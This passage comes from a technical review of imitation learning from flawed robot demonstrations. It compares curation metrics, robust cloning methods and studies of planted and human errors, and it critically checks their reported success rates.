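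*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such gains. Ding and Zhang checked the feedback that three larger teachers gave on a student's final answers to mathematics problems. Between 30.6% and 50.6% of it discouraged correct answers or encouraged incorrect ones, and the largest teacher was the least reliable. Students nevertheless improved about equally when they trained only on examples with misleading feedback, only on the others, or on both. Discouraging every unlikely word by a fixed amount, without a teacher, worked about as well.

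Part of the small gain on GSM-8K could have a similar cause. That explanation doesn't fit the addition task, where students went from chance to perfect accuracy and must have learned the sums from the teacher.

Neither test used a repeated error. In the addition task ρ was 1/7, so the condition allows error rates up to 87.5%, far above the 20% tested. The experiments support the claim that a learner can overcome scattered errors, but they don't test the 50% limit for identical errors.

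### Occasional slips and whole bad demonstrations

In this model, every step brings a new chance of error. In the cup data of Li and colleagues, one fact about a demonstration, whether it teaches the displaced release, determines all of its errors. Deleting bad demonstrations has very different effects in the two cases:

- With independent 5% errors over 100 steps, 0.95¹⁰⁰ of the demonstrations are entirely clean, or about 0.6%. Deleting every demonstration that contains an error would leave an average of 0.8 out of 130, even though 95% of the recorded actions are right.
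- With 30 bad demonstrations out of 130, 77% are entirely clean, and deletion leaves 100.

When errors are scattered, cutting the recordings into pieces saves much more. If each piece is ten steps long, 60% of the pieces contain no error. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) applies this idea to demonstrators who mislead the learner on purpose. The method divides each demonstration into equal parts and compares each part with demonstrations known to be good. It keeps the parts that resemble the good demonstrations, as well as unfamiliar parts that earn nearly as much reward. It then trains a separate policy for each stage of the task and links the policies together. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, this prevented misleading demonstrations from degrading performance.

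Dasgupta also warns that a demonstration can stay close to the good ones overall and still contain a few wrong moves at key states. The cup data fit this description because the branch point is short. Keeping the good parts of the 30 bad recordings would add little, because the other 100 already show how to reach for the cup and lift it.

When whole demonstrations are bad, the number of recordings needed does not grow exponentially with the length of the task, because 77% of the recordings are right from beginning to end however long the task is. In the model, a coherent wrong mode resembles a single slip at the branch point, with η equal to the local share and ρ equal to 1. The resemblance ends there, because a demonstrator who has gone wrong keeps following the wrong plan.

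Whom the learner asks also matters. About 77% of the answers at the branch point are right if a different operator gives each one, but every answer is wrong if they all come from one operator who has misunderstood the task. Sriraman and colleagues leave the study of errors that affect whole demonstrations to future work.

### Median-of-means

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, try to limit the influence of bad data without identifying it. They adapt a classical method for estimating an average from data with outliers. The method splits the numbers into random batches, averages each batch and takes the median of those averages. An outlier affects only its own batch's average, so the median stays reliable as long as most batches contain no outliers.

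The algorithm applies this to the training loss and trains two policies, a main one and a rival. If a share *p* of the observation-action pairs is corrupt, each round has three steps:

1. Shuffle the pairs and split them into batches of at most 1/(3*p*) pairs.
2. For each batch, calculate how much worse the main policy predicts the recorded actions than the rival does.
3. Find the batch with the median difference, and use it to adjust the main policy so that the difference shrinks and the rival so that it grows.

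The limit on batch size guarantees that most batches are clean. Of *N* pairs, *pN* are corrupt, and the limit requires at least 3*pN* batches, so at most a third of the batches contain a corrupt pair. The limit falls quickly as *p* rises, from three pairs per batch at 10% to one at 20%. When *p* is above one third, even a batch of one pair is too large, although the paper's definition of corruption allows any *p* below one half.

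The guarantee assumes a finite list Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's. Error is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of actions. The square of this distance, averaged over the states the expert visits, is at most on the order of log|Π|/*N* + τ. The first term matches the bound for behaviour cloning on clean data and shrinks as the dataset size *N* grows. The second term, τ, includes the optimisation error and a part proportional to *p* that more data does not remove.

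If wrong actions make up a share *p* of the data in every state, a policy that copies the data perfectly has a squared distance of at most *p*², which is less than *p*. The guarantee is therefore too loose to rule out a policy that repeats a consistent wrong action as often as the demonstrators did.

Liu and colleagues took demonstrations from trained controllers for four simulated walking and running robots and corrupted up to 20% of the actions. Plain behaviour cloning failed badly on the corrupted data, but their method earned nearly as much reward as behaviour cloning did on clean data. Their method took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to reach 95% of the expert's level as ordinary training on clean data did.

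The researchers set the bad actions randomly to −1 or +1, the ends of the allowed range, or drew them uniformly from the whole range, so they did not test errors that agree with one another. Even these random errors create a consistent bias. If both signs are equally likely, the bad actions average to zero instead of to the right action, so squared-error training on 15% bad pairs produces actions that are 15% too small. That may be why plain behaviour cloning did not improve when the dataset grew from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs.

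The cup data would probably be harder for this method. If every pair from the 30 bad demonstrations counts as corrupt, *p* is about 23% and each batch holds a single pair. Two policies that differ only at the branch point, where one heads for the target and the other for the displaced point, make the same predictions everywhere else in the task, so there is no difference between them on most batches. The median difference is then zero whichever policy is right, which gives no basis for choosing the good one.

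*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) instead starts with a small set of demonstrations that someone has verified. It trains a classifier to estimate how closely each whole demonstration in the larger dataset resembles that set. Demonstrations that look unlike the verified ones count for less in training, or not at all. The error bounds do not depend on the contamination rate, so in principle the method could work even when most demonstrations are wrong in the same way. But if the verified set leaves out a good way of doing the task, such as grasping the cup by the side, the method may discard demonstrations of it too.

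## Simulations with planted defects

In a simulator, researchers can plant a known defect in some demonstrations, train one policy with those demonstrations and another without them, and compare how often the two succeed. Bedi published three studies of this kind in June 2026. Each also tests whether curation can find the bad demonstrations and repair the policy.

### Mixed errors and one repeated error

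The first study uses a simple simulator that resembles one arm of ALOHA. A scripted controller grasps an object and carries it to a goal region. The controller is given the object's exact position and succeeds almost every time. The policy trained on its demonstrations gets only a noisy estimate of that position, with a standard deviation of 3 cm, along with the state of the arm and gripper and the time elapsed.

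Bedi damaged 40% of the demonstrations in each of two datasets. The first mixes four defects that Bedi calls subtle: shaking that persists from one step to the next, a fast regular tremor, recordings cut to about half their length, and detours in which the arm retraces part of its path before carrying on. In the second, every defective demonstration has the same early release, in which the gripper drops the object on the way to the goal.

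Every policy trained on 150 demonstrations, so filtering changed the quality of the data but not the amount. With the mixed, subtle defects, the policy succeeded in 55.3% of rollouts, compared with 72.0% after clean training. With early release, the repeated error, it succeeded in 36.0%, compared with 62.7%. The repeated error therefore lowered the success rate by about 27 percentage points, and the mixed errors lowered it by about 17.

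The two clean figures should be about the same, because both policies learned from 150 clean demonstrations of the same task. Bedi does not explain the 9-point gap between them, which is nearly as large as the difference between the two losses. With only three training runs per condition, the gap may be due to chance.

### What the curation metrics caught

Bedi tested seven metrics that score each demonstration without access to the labels. Five use only the actions:

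- Smoothness measures how evenly the speed of the movement changes.
- Entropy, despite its name, is the standard deviation of the actions, and more variation counts as better.
- Length is the length of the trajectory.
- The isolation forest is a standard outlier detector, applied here to summary statistics of the actions.
- The ensemble combines several action statistics into one score.

The other two also use the states the arm passed through. kNN (*k* nearest neighbours) measures how close a demonstration is to the ones most like it, and trajectory alignment measures how well the demonstration's path agrees with the dataset as a whole.

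The detection score in the table is the AUROC, the probability that a metric rates a random clean demonstration above a random defective one. A perfect metric scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the metric tends to rate defective demonstrations higher than clean ones. The success rates are for policies trained on the demonstrations that each metric rated highest.

| Metric | Subtle defects: detection | Subtle defects: success | Early release: detection | Early release: success |
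|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.968 | 71.3% | 0.543 | 35.3% |
| kNN | 0.871 | not reported | 0.863 | 48.0% |
| Length | 0.625 | 56.7% | 0.500 | 38.7% |
| Trajectory alignment | 0.528 | not reported | 0.762 | 37.3% |
| Smoothness | 0.478 | 70.0% | 0.244 | 27.3% |
| Ensemble | 0.002 | 56.0% | 0.291 | 32.0% |
| Entropy | 0.000 | 41.3% | 0.469 | 30.7% |
| No filtering | – | 55.3% | – | 36.0% |
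| Only clean demonstrations | – | 72.0% | – | 62.7% |

The isolation forest detected nearly all the subtle defects, and filtering with it closed almost the whole gap to clean training. It did little better than guessing on early release, where only kNN clearly improved the policy. Bedi puts that improvement at about a third of the gap, but the figures in the table give 45%.

The success rates for the subtle defects are very uncertain. Entropy and the ensemble both ranked nearly every defective demonstration above every clean one, yet the policies trained on their filtered data differed by 15 points in success rate. Smoothness detected defects no better than guessing, but the policy trained on its filtered data did almost as well as one trained on clean data. Smoothness may have caught the most harmful kinds of defect and missed the others, or the three runs may have been lucky. The standard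 deviation between runs was as high as 20 points, and Bedi treats these success rates as only suggestive.

### Why action statistics miss an early release

Every clean demonstration opens the gripper once, at the goal. An early release is the same command given too soon. It doesn't change the recording's length and barely changes the average action or its spread. Most of the defective demonstrations even scored higher on smoothness than the clean ones.

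Bedi concludes that the evidence is in where the arm went, not in how it moved. That is true of statistics that summarise a whole recording, but the gripper commands show when the gripper opened, and a metric based on that timing was the best detector in Bedi's second study. Bedi also chose the two families of defect so that one would show up in the action statistics and the other would not, which means the failure of the action-only metrics is partly due to the study's design.

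Consistent errors are also hard for outlier detectors because these detectors work best when each defect is rare, and here 40% of the dataset shares the same one. The subtle defects were of four kinds, some of which varied randomly, so each defect was more unusual. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because kNN also relies on closeness to other demonstrations and still detected the early releases.

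### Does noise wash out?

Bedi writes that subtle defects "wash out as demonstrations accumulate". The experiment does not test this, because the number of demonstrations stays at 150 throughout. With 150 demonstrations, the subtle defects still lower performance by 17 points.

Detours, like truncated recordings, are subtle defects that don't average to zero. A detour records backward movement where the right action is forward, and no other demonstration errs in the opposite direction. The results pool all four kinds of defect, so they don't separate the loss caused by the shaking and tremor from the rest.

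Foland, Cohn and colleagues (2025) varied both the noise and the number of demonstrations in *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?* In their simulated task, two robot arms lift a box and put it on a shelf. The grippers have to stay in a fixed position relative to each other, or the box may fall. An operator recorded 200 demonstrations with the grippers locked this way, and the researchers replayed them with three levels of random disturbance. The disturbance averages to zero but drifts over time, as a hand does. At the highest level, it moved the grippers out of position by 2 cm on average, but the demonstrations still succeeded.

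They trained diffusion policies on 50 to 200 demonstrations at each level. With 50, the strongest noise raised the policy's position error by 26%, from 1.38 to 1.74 cm. With 200, it raised the error by only 6.6%, from 1.22 to 1.30 cm. The noise's effect on precision shrank as data accumulated, as the averaging argument predicts.

Success rates were more sensitive to noise. A policy trained on 50 clean demonstrations carried the box with both grippers more often than one trained on 200 of the noisiest. The mildest noise did no harm and may have helped slightly, perhaps because the policy saw a wider range of situations.

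The shape of the noise matters too. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* also tested other kinds of zero-mean noise at the same corruption rate. Plain behaviour cloning succeeded in 44.4% of rollouts with Gaussian noise, 74.8% with uniform noise and 54.0% with Laplacian noise, which has more extreme values. A mixture of Gaussian and uniform noise reduced success to 17.8%, and the paper does not explain why. Adding a constant offset to the uniform noise reduced success from 74.8% to zero, but the offset also more than doubled the typical error, so part of that drop comes from the size of the error alone.

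### When most demonstrations are wrong

*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) repeats the early-release test in LIBERO, a benchmark that simulates physical contact. The robot has to lift a bowl and carry it to a plate. The policy is a small network whose inputs include the current phase of the task: approach, descent, lift or transport. Of the 80 demonstrations, 16 are clean. In the other 64, the gripper opens at a random moment in the middle of the lift. The policy's success rate was 3.3% when trained on all 80 demonstrations and 93.3% when trained on only the 16 clean ones.

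At 80% contamination, most of the demonstrations do the task the wrong way. A policy that copies its data well should fail, so the 3.3% is not evidence of how much damage a minority of wrong demonstrations can do.

The recordings also differ in length. A clean demonstration ends after about 325 steps, when the bowl is on the plate. After an early release, the arm continues without the bowl until the time limit of 500 steps. A metric that sums or averages over the whole recording can therefore separate the two groups without measuring the error. Five metrics, including length itself, reached a perfect detection score on full recordings. Bedi then cut every recording to 324 steps, the length of the shortest clean one, and most of the scores fell sharply.

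| Metric | Detection, full recordings | Detection, equal lengths | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1.000 | 0.761 | 91.1% |
| Trajectory alignment | 1.000 | 0.638 | 90.0% |
| Entropy | 0.000 | 0.280 | 77.8% |
| Smoothness | 0.979 | 0.447 | 63.3% |
| kNN | 1.000 | 0.712 | 58.9% |
| Gripper timing | 0.957 | 0.804 | 13.3% |
| Isolation forest | 1.000 | 0.440 | 3.3% |
| Length | 1.000 | 0.500 | not reported |

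(Some definitions differ from the first study. Entropy now counts less variation as better, and the ensemble is the average of smoothness and gripper timing.)

A recording that reaches the time limit is a useful warning in practice. But releasing a cup slightly off target takes about as long as releasing it on target, so a metric that relies on length would miss that error.

Bedi reports a rank correlation of −0.14 between detection and policy success, so better detectors did not produce better policies. The correlation calculated from the table is +0.07. Both values are close to zero, but with only seven metrics the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.8. Gripper timing was the best detector, yet the policy trained on its filtered set succeeded only 13.3% of the time. Bedi attributes this to the metric keeping defective demonstrations in which the gripper opened relatively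 late and discarding some clean ones.

Three of the metrics used known clean demonstrations, which a practitioner may not have. Trajectory alignment compared each recording with their average, kNN measured its distance to them, and the isolation forest learned from them what normal actions look like. The metrics in the first study used only the contaminated dataset. Anyone who already has a clean set could just train on it, since 16 clean demonstrations were enough for 93.3% on this task. The ensemble reached 91.1% without a clean set.

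### Forty-four bad demonstrations and 90% success

Each filter kept the 60 highest-scoring demonstrations. Only 16 clean ones existed, so every filtered set contained at least 44 defective ones, or 73%. Even a perfect filter would have lowered the defective share only from 80% to 73%, yet success rose from 3.3% to about 90% with two of the metrics. Bedi does not explain this increase or report how many clean demonstrations each filter kept, which would be the first thing to check.

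One possible explanation is that the local share of wrong actions is much lower than 80%, because the releases happen at different moments. Halfway through the release period, the 16 clean recordings and about 32 of the defective ones still hold the bowl. Of these 48, only the few that let go in the next instant show the wrong action. A network that relies on the gripper's current position would therefore keep it closed, while one that relies on the phase and the height of the hand would open it, because most recordings show an open gripper by the end of the lift. A small change in the data or a different random seed might switch training from one solution to the other.

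The variation between runs fits this idea. For kNN, two runs near 90% and one at zero would give the mean of 58.9% and standard deviation of 41.7 points. If training is this unstable, a filter can look excellent or useless depending on a few demonstrations or on chance, and three runs are too few to rank the metrics.

### Scoring each phase separately

An early release affects only the lift, so a metric computed on the lift alone might detect it more easily. In *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, Bedi (2026) tested a version of this idea on three LIBERO tasks, again with 16 clean and 64 defective demonstrations. The method ranks all demonstrations in each of four phases, using a metric chosen for that phase, and then averages each demonstration's four ranks. To choose the metrics, Bedi trained and tested a policy with each candidate.

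The study compares this with a global strategy, which applies one metric to the whole recording, and a uniform strategy, which applies the same metric in every phase and combines the scores. The success rates are averages over five training runs.

| Training data | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only clean demonstrations | 93.3% | 90.7% | 97.3% |
| Global metric | 92.0% | 58.0% | 30.7% |
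| Same metric in every phase | 91.3% | 83.3% | 48.0% |
| Different metric for each phase | 86.0% | 78.0% | 22.7% |
| No filtering | 10.7% | 64.0% | 13.3% |

Choosing a separate metric for each phase was never the best of the three strategies and was the worst on two tasks. Bedi attributes this to dilution, since only the lift contains the defect and the other three phases contribute unrelated ranks. As a rough estimate, if the lift ranking were perfect and the other three were random, averaging all four would reduce the detection score from 1 to about 0.75.

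Dilution cannot be the whole explanation, because the uniform strategy also combines scores from all four phases, yet it did better on every task. Perhaps a metric such as gripper timing gives nearly equal scores in phases where nothing goes wrong, so it adds little noise to the combined score.

The differences are also less certain than they appear from the averages. On the second task, the five runs with the global metric succeeded in 90%, 3%, 0%, 97% and 100% of rollouts. On the third, two of the five runs account for almost all of the uniform strategy's lead over phase-by-phase selection. The unfiltered policy's 64.0% on the second task contradicts Bedi's statement that unfiltered training collapsed to single digits on every task.

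Bedi also argues that metrics must be chosen anew for each task because no phase had the same winner on any two tasks. But the paper's own list of winners shows that every phase had the same winner on two of the three tasks. For example, the isolation forest won the approach phase on the first two tasks, and gripper timing won the lift on the first and third. The studies give no reason to prefer phase-by-phase scoring, but they tested only a defect confined to one phase.

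All these filters keep or drop whole demonstrations. In *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) instead keep the useful part of a flawed demonstration. A diffusion policy determines the overall plan while its action sequence is still very noisy, and the fine movements near the end, when little noise remains. The researchers therefore train on jittery demonstrations only at high noise levels, where the jitter is invisible. Demonstrations of the wrong task can contribute at low noise levels, where they still teach skills such as grasping. Adding jittery demonstrations in this way improved the policy without making its motion less smooth. The method needs a trusted set of good demonstrations, and someone has to know which other data are flawed.

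### Damage at different contamination shares

The simulated datasets in *REDIRECT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) resemble Li and colleagues' cup data, which had 23% contamination, more closely than Bedi's datasets do. *REDIRECT* combined 100 clean demonstrations with 30 that repeat the same error, in tasks of picking up, pushing and stacking cubes. In the bad demonstrations, the robot grasps, pushes or places the cube 5 or 6 cm off target. Policies trained with these demonstrations succeeded 68.2% of the time on average, compared with 93.1% for policies trained without them. The researchers tested each policy from 100 new starting positions and repeated the training three times.

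They also built a stacking dataset with three kinds of error and ten demonstrations of each. One kind affects the path to the grasp, another the path while carrying, and the third the final placement. The success rate was 63.3%, compared with 89.3% after training on clean demonstrations. Dividing the bad demonstrations among three errors did not make them harmless, probably because errors at different stages of a task cannot cancel one another.

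The next table compares these results with Bedi's. Its last column gives contaminated success as a fraction of clean success.

| Share defective | Simulated task | Clean | Contaminated | Success retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | Three cube tasks, one repeated error each | 93.1% | 68.2% | 73% |
| 23% | Stacking, three kinds of error | 89.3% | 63.3% | 71% |
| 40% | Simple pick-and-place | 62.7% | 36.0% | 57% |
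| 80% | LIBERO task 1 | 93.3% | 10.7% | 11% |
| 80% | LIBERO task 2 | 90.7% | 64.0% | 71% |
| 80% | LIBERO task 3 | 97.3% | 13.3% | 14% |

If a policy failed as often as its demonstrations were defective, it would retain 77% of its success with 23% defective demonstrations, 60% with 40% and 20% with 80%. Five of the six results are within ten percentage points of this rule, which matches the earlier prediction for policies that sample their actions or replay the nearest recording. The comparison is rough because the tasks, policies and errors all differ. In a block-pushing task, Li and colleagues reversed 28% of the demonstrations so that they led to a mirrored goal, which lowered success by 14.8 points.

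A proper test would vary only the share of corrupted demonstrations. Pandian and Baheri did this for random errors in four simulated walking and running tasks, raising the share from 20% to 100%. They added Gaussian noise to the actions, with a standard deviation of 0.8 times the typical action range, and also tested corrupted states, transitions and rewards. Across these tests, plain behaviour cloning retained roughly 1 − 0.8α of the reward it earned with clean demonstrations, where α is the corrupted share, which would be 68% at 40% contamination.

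These results need caution. Pandian and Baheri write that plain cloning falls below half of its clean reward when about 40% of demonstrations are corrupted, but their formula gives 62.5%. Their own weighting method earned nearly full reward on some tasks even when every training demonstration was corrupted, although the verified demonstrations only set the weights and no weighting can turn corrupted demonstrations into clean ones. The sweep also has no condition in which the bad demonstrations agree on one wrong action, so it cannot show whether damage from a consistent error grows steadily with the error's share or jumps once the error becomes the majority.

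*The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) varies both the share of weaker demonstrations and the size of the dataset, but the weaker demonstrations come from less skilled people instead of planted defects. On one task, about 62 of them were as useful as 40 better ones.

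## Demonstrations collected from people

In the simulations above, researchers chose the defects and knew which demonstrations contained them. People who operate a robot badly make a mixture of errors. They fumble, overshoot and try again, differently each time, and some also have habits that recur in every recording. Most of the documented errors of untrained users are inconsistent, but these errors don't average to zero, and in some tests they damaged a policy more than a repeated error did.

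### Better and worse operators

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) released robomimic, a collection of datasets that later studies reuse. Six people used smartphones to control a simulated arm, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. The researchers grouped them as two "better", two "okay" and two "worse" operators. Even the worse operators eventually completed the task, but moving a drink can from one bin to another took them 304 steps on average, compared with 143 for the better operators.

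The researchers trained two kinds of policy on these groups. Plain behaviour cloning minimises squared error. BC-RNN uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of recent steps, and outputs a mixture of bell-shaped distributions over actions. The table gives success rates for the can task and for Square, in which the arm fits a square nut over a rod.

| Training demonstrations | Can, plain cloning | Can, BC-RNN | Square, plain cloning | Square, BC-RNN |
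|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 worse | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 okay | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 better | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 better and 100 worse | 76.0% | 100% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| 100 better and 100 okay | 90.7% | 100% | 56.7% | 74.0% |

When each policy learned from one group of operators alone, its performance depended heavily on their skill. Adding the worse operators' demonstrations to the better ones hurt plain behavioral cloning but helped BC-RNN. On Square, adding the worse operators' demonstrations helped BC-RNN almost as much as adding the okay operators' did. More demonstrations from a skilled operator would have helped even more, since BC-RNN reached 84.0% on Square with 200 of them.

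Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, attribute the benefit of weak operators' demonstrations to exploration. A clumsy operator takes the arm to places a skilled one never visits, then shows how to finish from there. DART gets the same benefit from injected noise. Deleting every demonstration by a weak operator may therefore make a good policy worse.

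Mandlekar and colleagues also built Can-Paired, an early example of a dataset with a coherent wrong mode. One experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one placing the can in the correct bin and one tossing it out of the workspace. The good and bad demonstrations look similar until the robot has grasped the can. BC-RNN trained on both kinds succeeded in 70.0% of rollouts, although 100 good demonstrations alone are enough for a nearly perfect policy on this task.

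A policy that tossed the can as often as its demonstrations did would succeed only 50% of the time. Part of the difference probably arises because the researchers tested each policy 40 times during training, with 50 rollouts each time, and reported the best result. If a policy's true success rate were 50% throughout, and the tests were independent, the best of 40 would still average about 65%. Reporting the best result also raises the other robomimic figures, though by less when they are near 100%.

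### What untrained users get wrong

Sojib and Begum wanted errors from people who had never used a robot. They recruited 15 such users, who controlled the arm by rotating a phone and moving a sliding button in an app, and released the recordings as Layman V1.0. The dataset has 1,200 demonstrations of three simulated tasks and two on a real arm, closing a drawer and moving a spoon into a cup. They sorted the errors into three types:

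- In Type 1, the user struggles with the controls and wanders off course but finishes the task.
- In Type 2, the user fails, either after similar struggles or after a mostly good performance that goes wrong at the end.
- In Type 3, the operator fails on purpose, for example by throwing the object away. An expert recorded these for the simulated tasks, and lay users contributed some on the real arm.

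Only the first two occurred naturally. The researchers say that lay users rarely fail on purpose, and they included deliberate failures for comparison with Can-Paired. We therefore can't use Layman V1.0 to estimate how often a group of users will all misunderstand a task in the same way.

To measure how much bad demonstrations hurt performance, Sojib and Begum replaced 20% of an expert's demonstrations with bad ones of a single type and trained BC-RNN on the mixed dataset.

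| Task | Expert only | 20% Type 1 | 20% Type 2 | 20% Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 99% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| Can | 69% | 60% | 59% | 64% |
| Square | 57% | 25% | 23% | 45% |
| Drawer (real arm) | 100% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Spoon (real arm) | 100% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

In the three simulated tasks, policies trained on demonstrations with deliberate errors kept 79%, 93% and 79% of their original success. These figures are close to the 80% expected if a policy fails as often as its demonstrations are bad. Natural errors were more harmful in all three tasks and cut success on Square by more than half.

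One likely reason is that training pools all the observation-action pairs, so a slow demonstration counts for more than a quick one. On Square, the worse robomimic operators took 357 steps on average and a skilled one took 151. If the lay users were equally slow, their 20% of the demonstrations would supply 37% of the training pairs. Backing away from the nut to try again also misleads a policy in the same way as the detours in Bedi's simulations, so struggling isn't zero-mean noise.

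Some of the extra damage may come from mixing operators or interfaces rather than from errors. The same expert recorded both the good and the deliberately bad demonstrations for Lift and Can, while the lay users differed from the expert in style as well as in errors. For Square, the expert demonstrations came from robomimic, whose operators used a different app. A test with successful, efficient demonstrations by lay users would separate the effect of errors from these other differences, but the study has none. The real-arm figures are all multiples of 10%, which suggests few trials.

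### Looking for the demonstrations that disagree

Sojib and Begum's detection method, Behavior Cloning for Error Discovery (BED), needs no labels. It gives each demonstration *i* a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and trains the weights together with a policy, minimising

Σ *w*ᵢ*E*ᵢ + *k*(*mN* − Σ *w*ᵢ)²,

where *E*ᵢ is the policy's average squared error on demonstration *i*, *N* is the number of demonstrations, *m* is the fraction the user believes to be good and *k* sets the strength of the second term. That term stops the weights from all falling to zero. The cheapest way to keep their total near *mN* is to take weight away from the demonstrations that the policy predicts worst. As those lose weight, the policy fits the others better, and the gap widens. The full version also penalises demonstrations whose path is far from the weighted average path. At the end, BED rounds each weight to 0 or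 1, and the final policy trains on the demonstrations with weight 1.

The method assumes that most demonstrations are good and that good ones resemble one another, while bad ones vary. With *m* set to the true value of 80%, BED missed 8 of 104 Type 1 demonstrations across the five tasks, 15 of 104 Type 2 and 27 of 104 Type 3. On the can task, it missed 13 of the 30 deliberate failures. Sojib and Begum explain that an expert who throws the can away still handles it efficiently, so much of the recording looks right.

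Suppose 20% of the demonstrations follow a coherent wrong mode and take the same action, a distance Δ from the right one. At the branch point, a squared-error policy averages the two actions, as described earlier, and settles 0.2Δ from the right one. Its squared error is then 0.64Δ² on the bad demonstrations and 0.04Δ² on the good ones. This 16-fold difference lasts only while the two groups are in similar states. Once their paths separate, the network can fit both groups, and *E*ᵢ averages the error over the whole recording, which dilutes the short period of disagreement. A coherent wrong mode is therefore much harder to detect than a user who struggles from beginning to end.

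The majority assumption also has to hold locally. In the table-corner example, 20 of the 26 cup demonstrations are wrong. BED would probably keep those 20 and discard the six good ones because they disagree with the majority.

On Type 2 errors, filtering with BED raised success from 71% to 90% on Lift, from 59% to 67% on Can and from 23% to 52% on Square. Both real-arm policies reached 100%. The filtered datasets were about a fifth smaller than the expert-only ones but produced policies that did nearly as well, so the bad demonstrations had lowered success more than the shortage of good ones. Sojib and Begum did not report training a policy on data from which BED had filtered Type 3 errors, so the study doesn't show whether the method restores the success lost to consistent errors.

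A later version, in *Curating Non-Expert Demonstrations for Safer Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Ghattas and Begum, 2025), drops less data. Its second stage divides demonstrations into subtasks and removes only the most unusual segments, because failed demonstrations often contain useful parts.

### Letting the policy try each strategy

A demonstration can succeed and still teach a bad habit. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, give the example of picking up a spoon by the edge of its head. A careful person can do it, but the spoon slips out of the robot's grasp when a policy tries to copy the movement. Their method, Demo-SCORE, uses the policy's own failures to find such demonstrations:

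1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations and save several versions of it along the way.
2. Run each saved version on the task and record which rollouts succeed.
3. For each version except the last, train a small classifier that looks at the robot's state at one moment and predicts whether the rollout will succeed.
4. Keep the classifier that best predicts the outcomes of the last version's rollouts.
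5. Apply it to every state in each original demonstration, and average the predicted chances of success.
6. Drop the demonstrations that score below the classifier's average on its training rollouts, and retrain or fine-tune the policy on the others.

The fourth step matters because a classifier can learn accidental features of one set of rollouts. On a simulated version of Square, the average success rate was 88.5% without this step and 94.4% with it, compared with 79.9% for the policy trained on all the data. Ten rollouts from each saved version were enough to reach 92.0%.

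Chen and colleagues report average gains in success rate of 15 to 35 points in simulation, and gains of 15 to 40 points on four tasks with a real ALOHA robot. Each real-robot figure comes from 30 trials, so a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 15 points either way, but the average gain of almost 30 points is too large to dismiss. On a longer task of filling a cup with jellybeans, using partly crowdsourced demonstrations, the new policy finished in 20% of trials, up from none with the original.

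Rollouts reveal problems that are hidden in the demonstrations because the dataset contains only successful attempts and doesn't record how narrowly each one succeeded. Suppose a grasp works if the gripper lands within 5 mm of the right spot. An operator whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 mm will succeed 99% of the time, but a policy that copies the same grasp with a standard deviation of 5 mm will succeed only 68% of the time. If the grasp tolerated errors of up to 15 mm, both would succeed almost every time. The operator may also have information that is missing from the policy's observations. In one simulated task, some of the scripted demonstrations moved the arms into positions that could block the camera's view of the peg and socket.

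The failures would be hard to predict from the training loss, because a policy can imitate an unreliable grasp quite accurately and still drop the object. Chen and colleagues also tried giving less weight to demonstrations with a high loss, but on Square this did no better than using all the data.

These unreliable strategies resemble a consistent error because they recur across demonstrations. On the real robot, Demo-SCORE tended to remove demonstrations of approaching a strawberry from above or gripping a marker pen by the edge of its cap. The resemblance is only partial because Chen and colleagues first discard failed demonstrations. They also created much of the variety in strategies themselves, by adding scripted strategies in simulation and deliberately recording different grasps on the real robot.

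Demo-SCORE should in principle catch demonstrations that release a cup in the wrong place, provided that someone scores the resulting rollouts as failures. In the cup data of Li and colleagues, 53% of the frames in the bad demonstrations come at or after the branch point, so the classifier could use many states to identify them. But its only input is the robot's own position. If the target moves from trial to trial, the same arm position can be right in one trial and wrong in the next. The method also requires the policy to reproduce the demonstrated strategies. If the policy blends two release points or never uses one of them, its rollouts provide little information about the demonstrations of those release points. The classifier also can't learn anything useful if the policy always fails, although the Demo-SCORE team avoided this problem in the jellybean task by scoring each subtask.

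### Adjusting the demonstrations instead

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, keep every demonstration but change what the policy learns from it. They assume that all the operators are trying to show the same policy, and that each recorded action is the intended one plus an error. Their method, Counter-BC, therefore lets the policy choose any action within a radius *r* of the recorded one. It samples alternatives within that radius, weights them by how probable they are under the current policy, and trains the policy to make those with higher weights more probable.

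The loss is lowest when the policy confidently picks one action inside the radius at every recorded state. Since a neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, it learns a simple rule that passes close to all the data. The method reduces to ordinary behaviour cloning if the radius *r* is zero, but if *r* is too large, the policy becomes too simple and loses details of the task. Sagheb and Losey recommend a radius between 0.2 and 0.5 after scaling the actions to a maximum size of 1.

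Counter-BC was tested on demonstrations collected from 20 people in three simulated tasks and a game of air hockey with a real robot arm. The arm hit the puck more often when trained with Counter-BC than with plain cloning or two other methods for imperfect demonstrations. On robomimic's can task, with demonstrations from all six operators, Counter-BC's success rate was 21% higher in relative terms than plain cloning's and 15% higher than a recurrent policy's. The recurrent policy was simpler than the BC-RNN of Mandlekar and colleagues, which reached 100% with the full set of 300 demonstrations. Counter-BC's advantage may therefore depend on having less data or a weaker policy.

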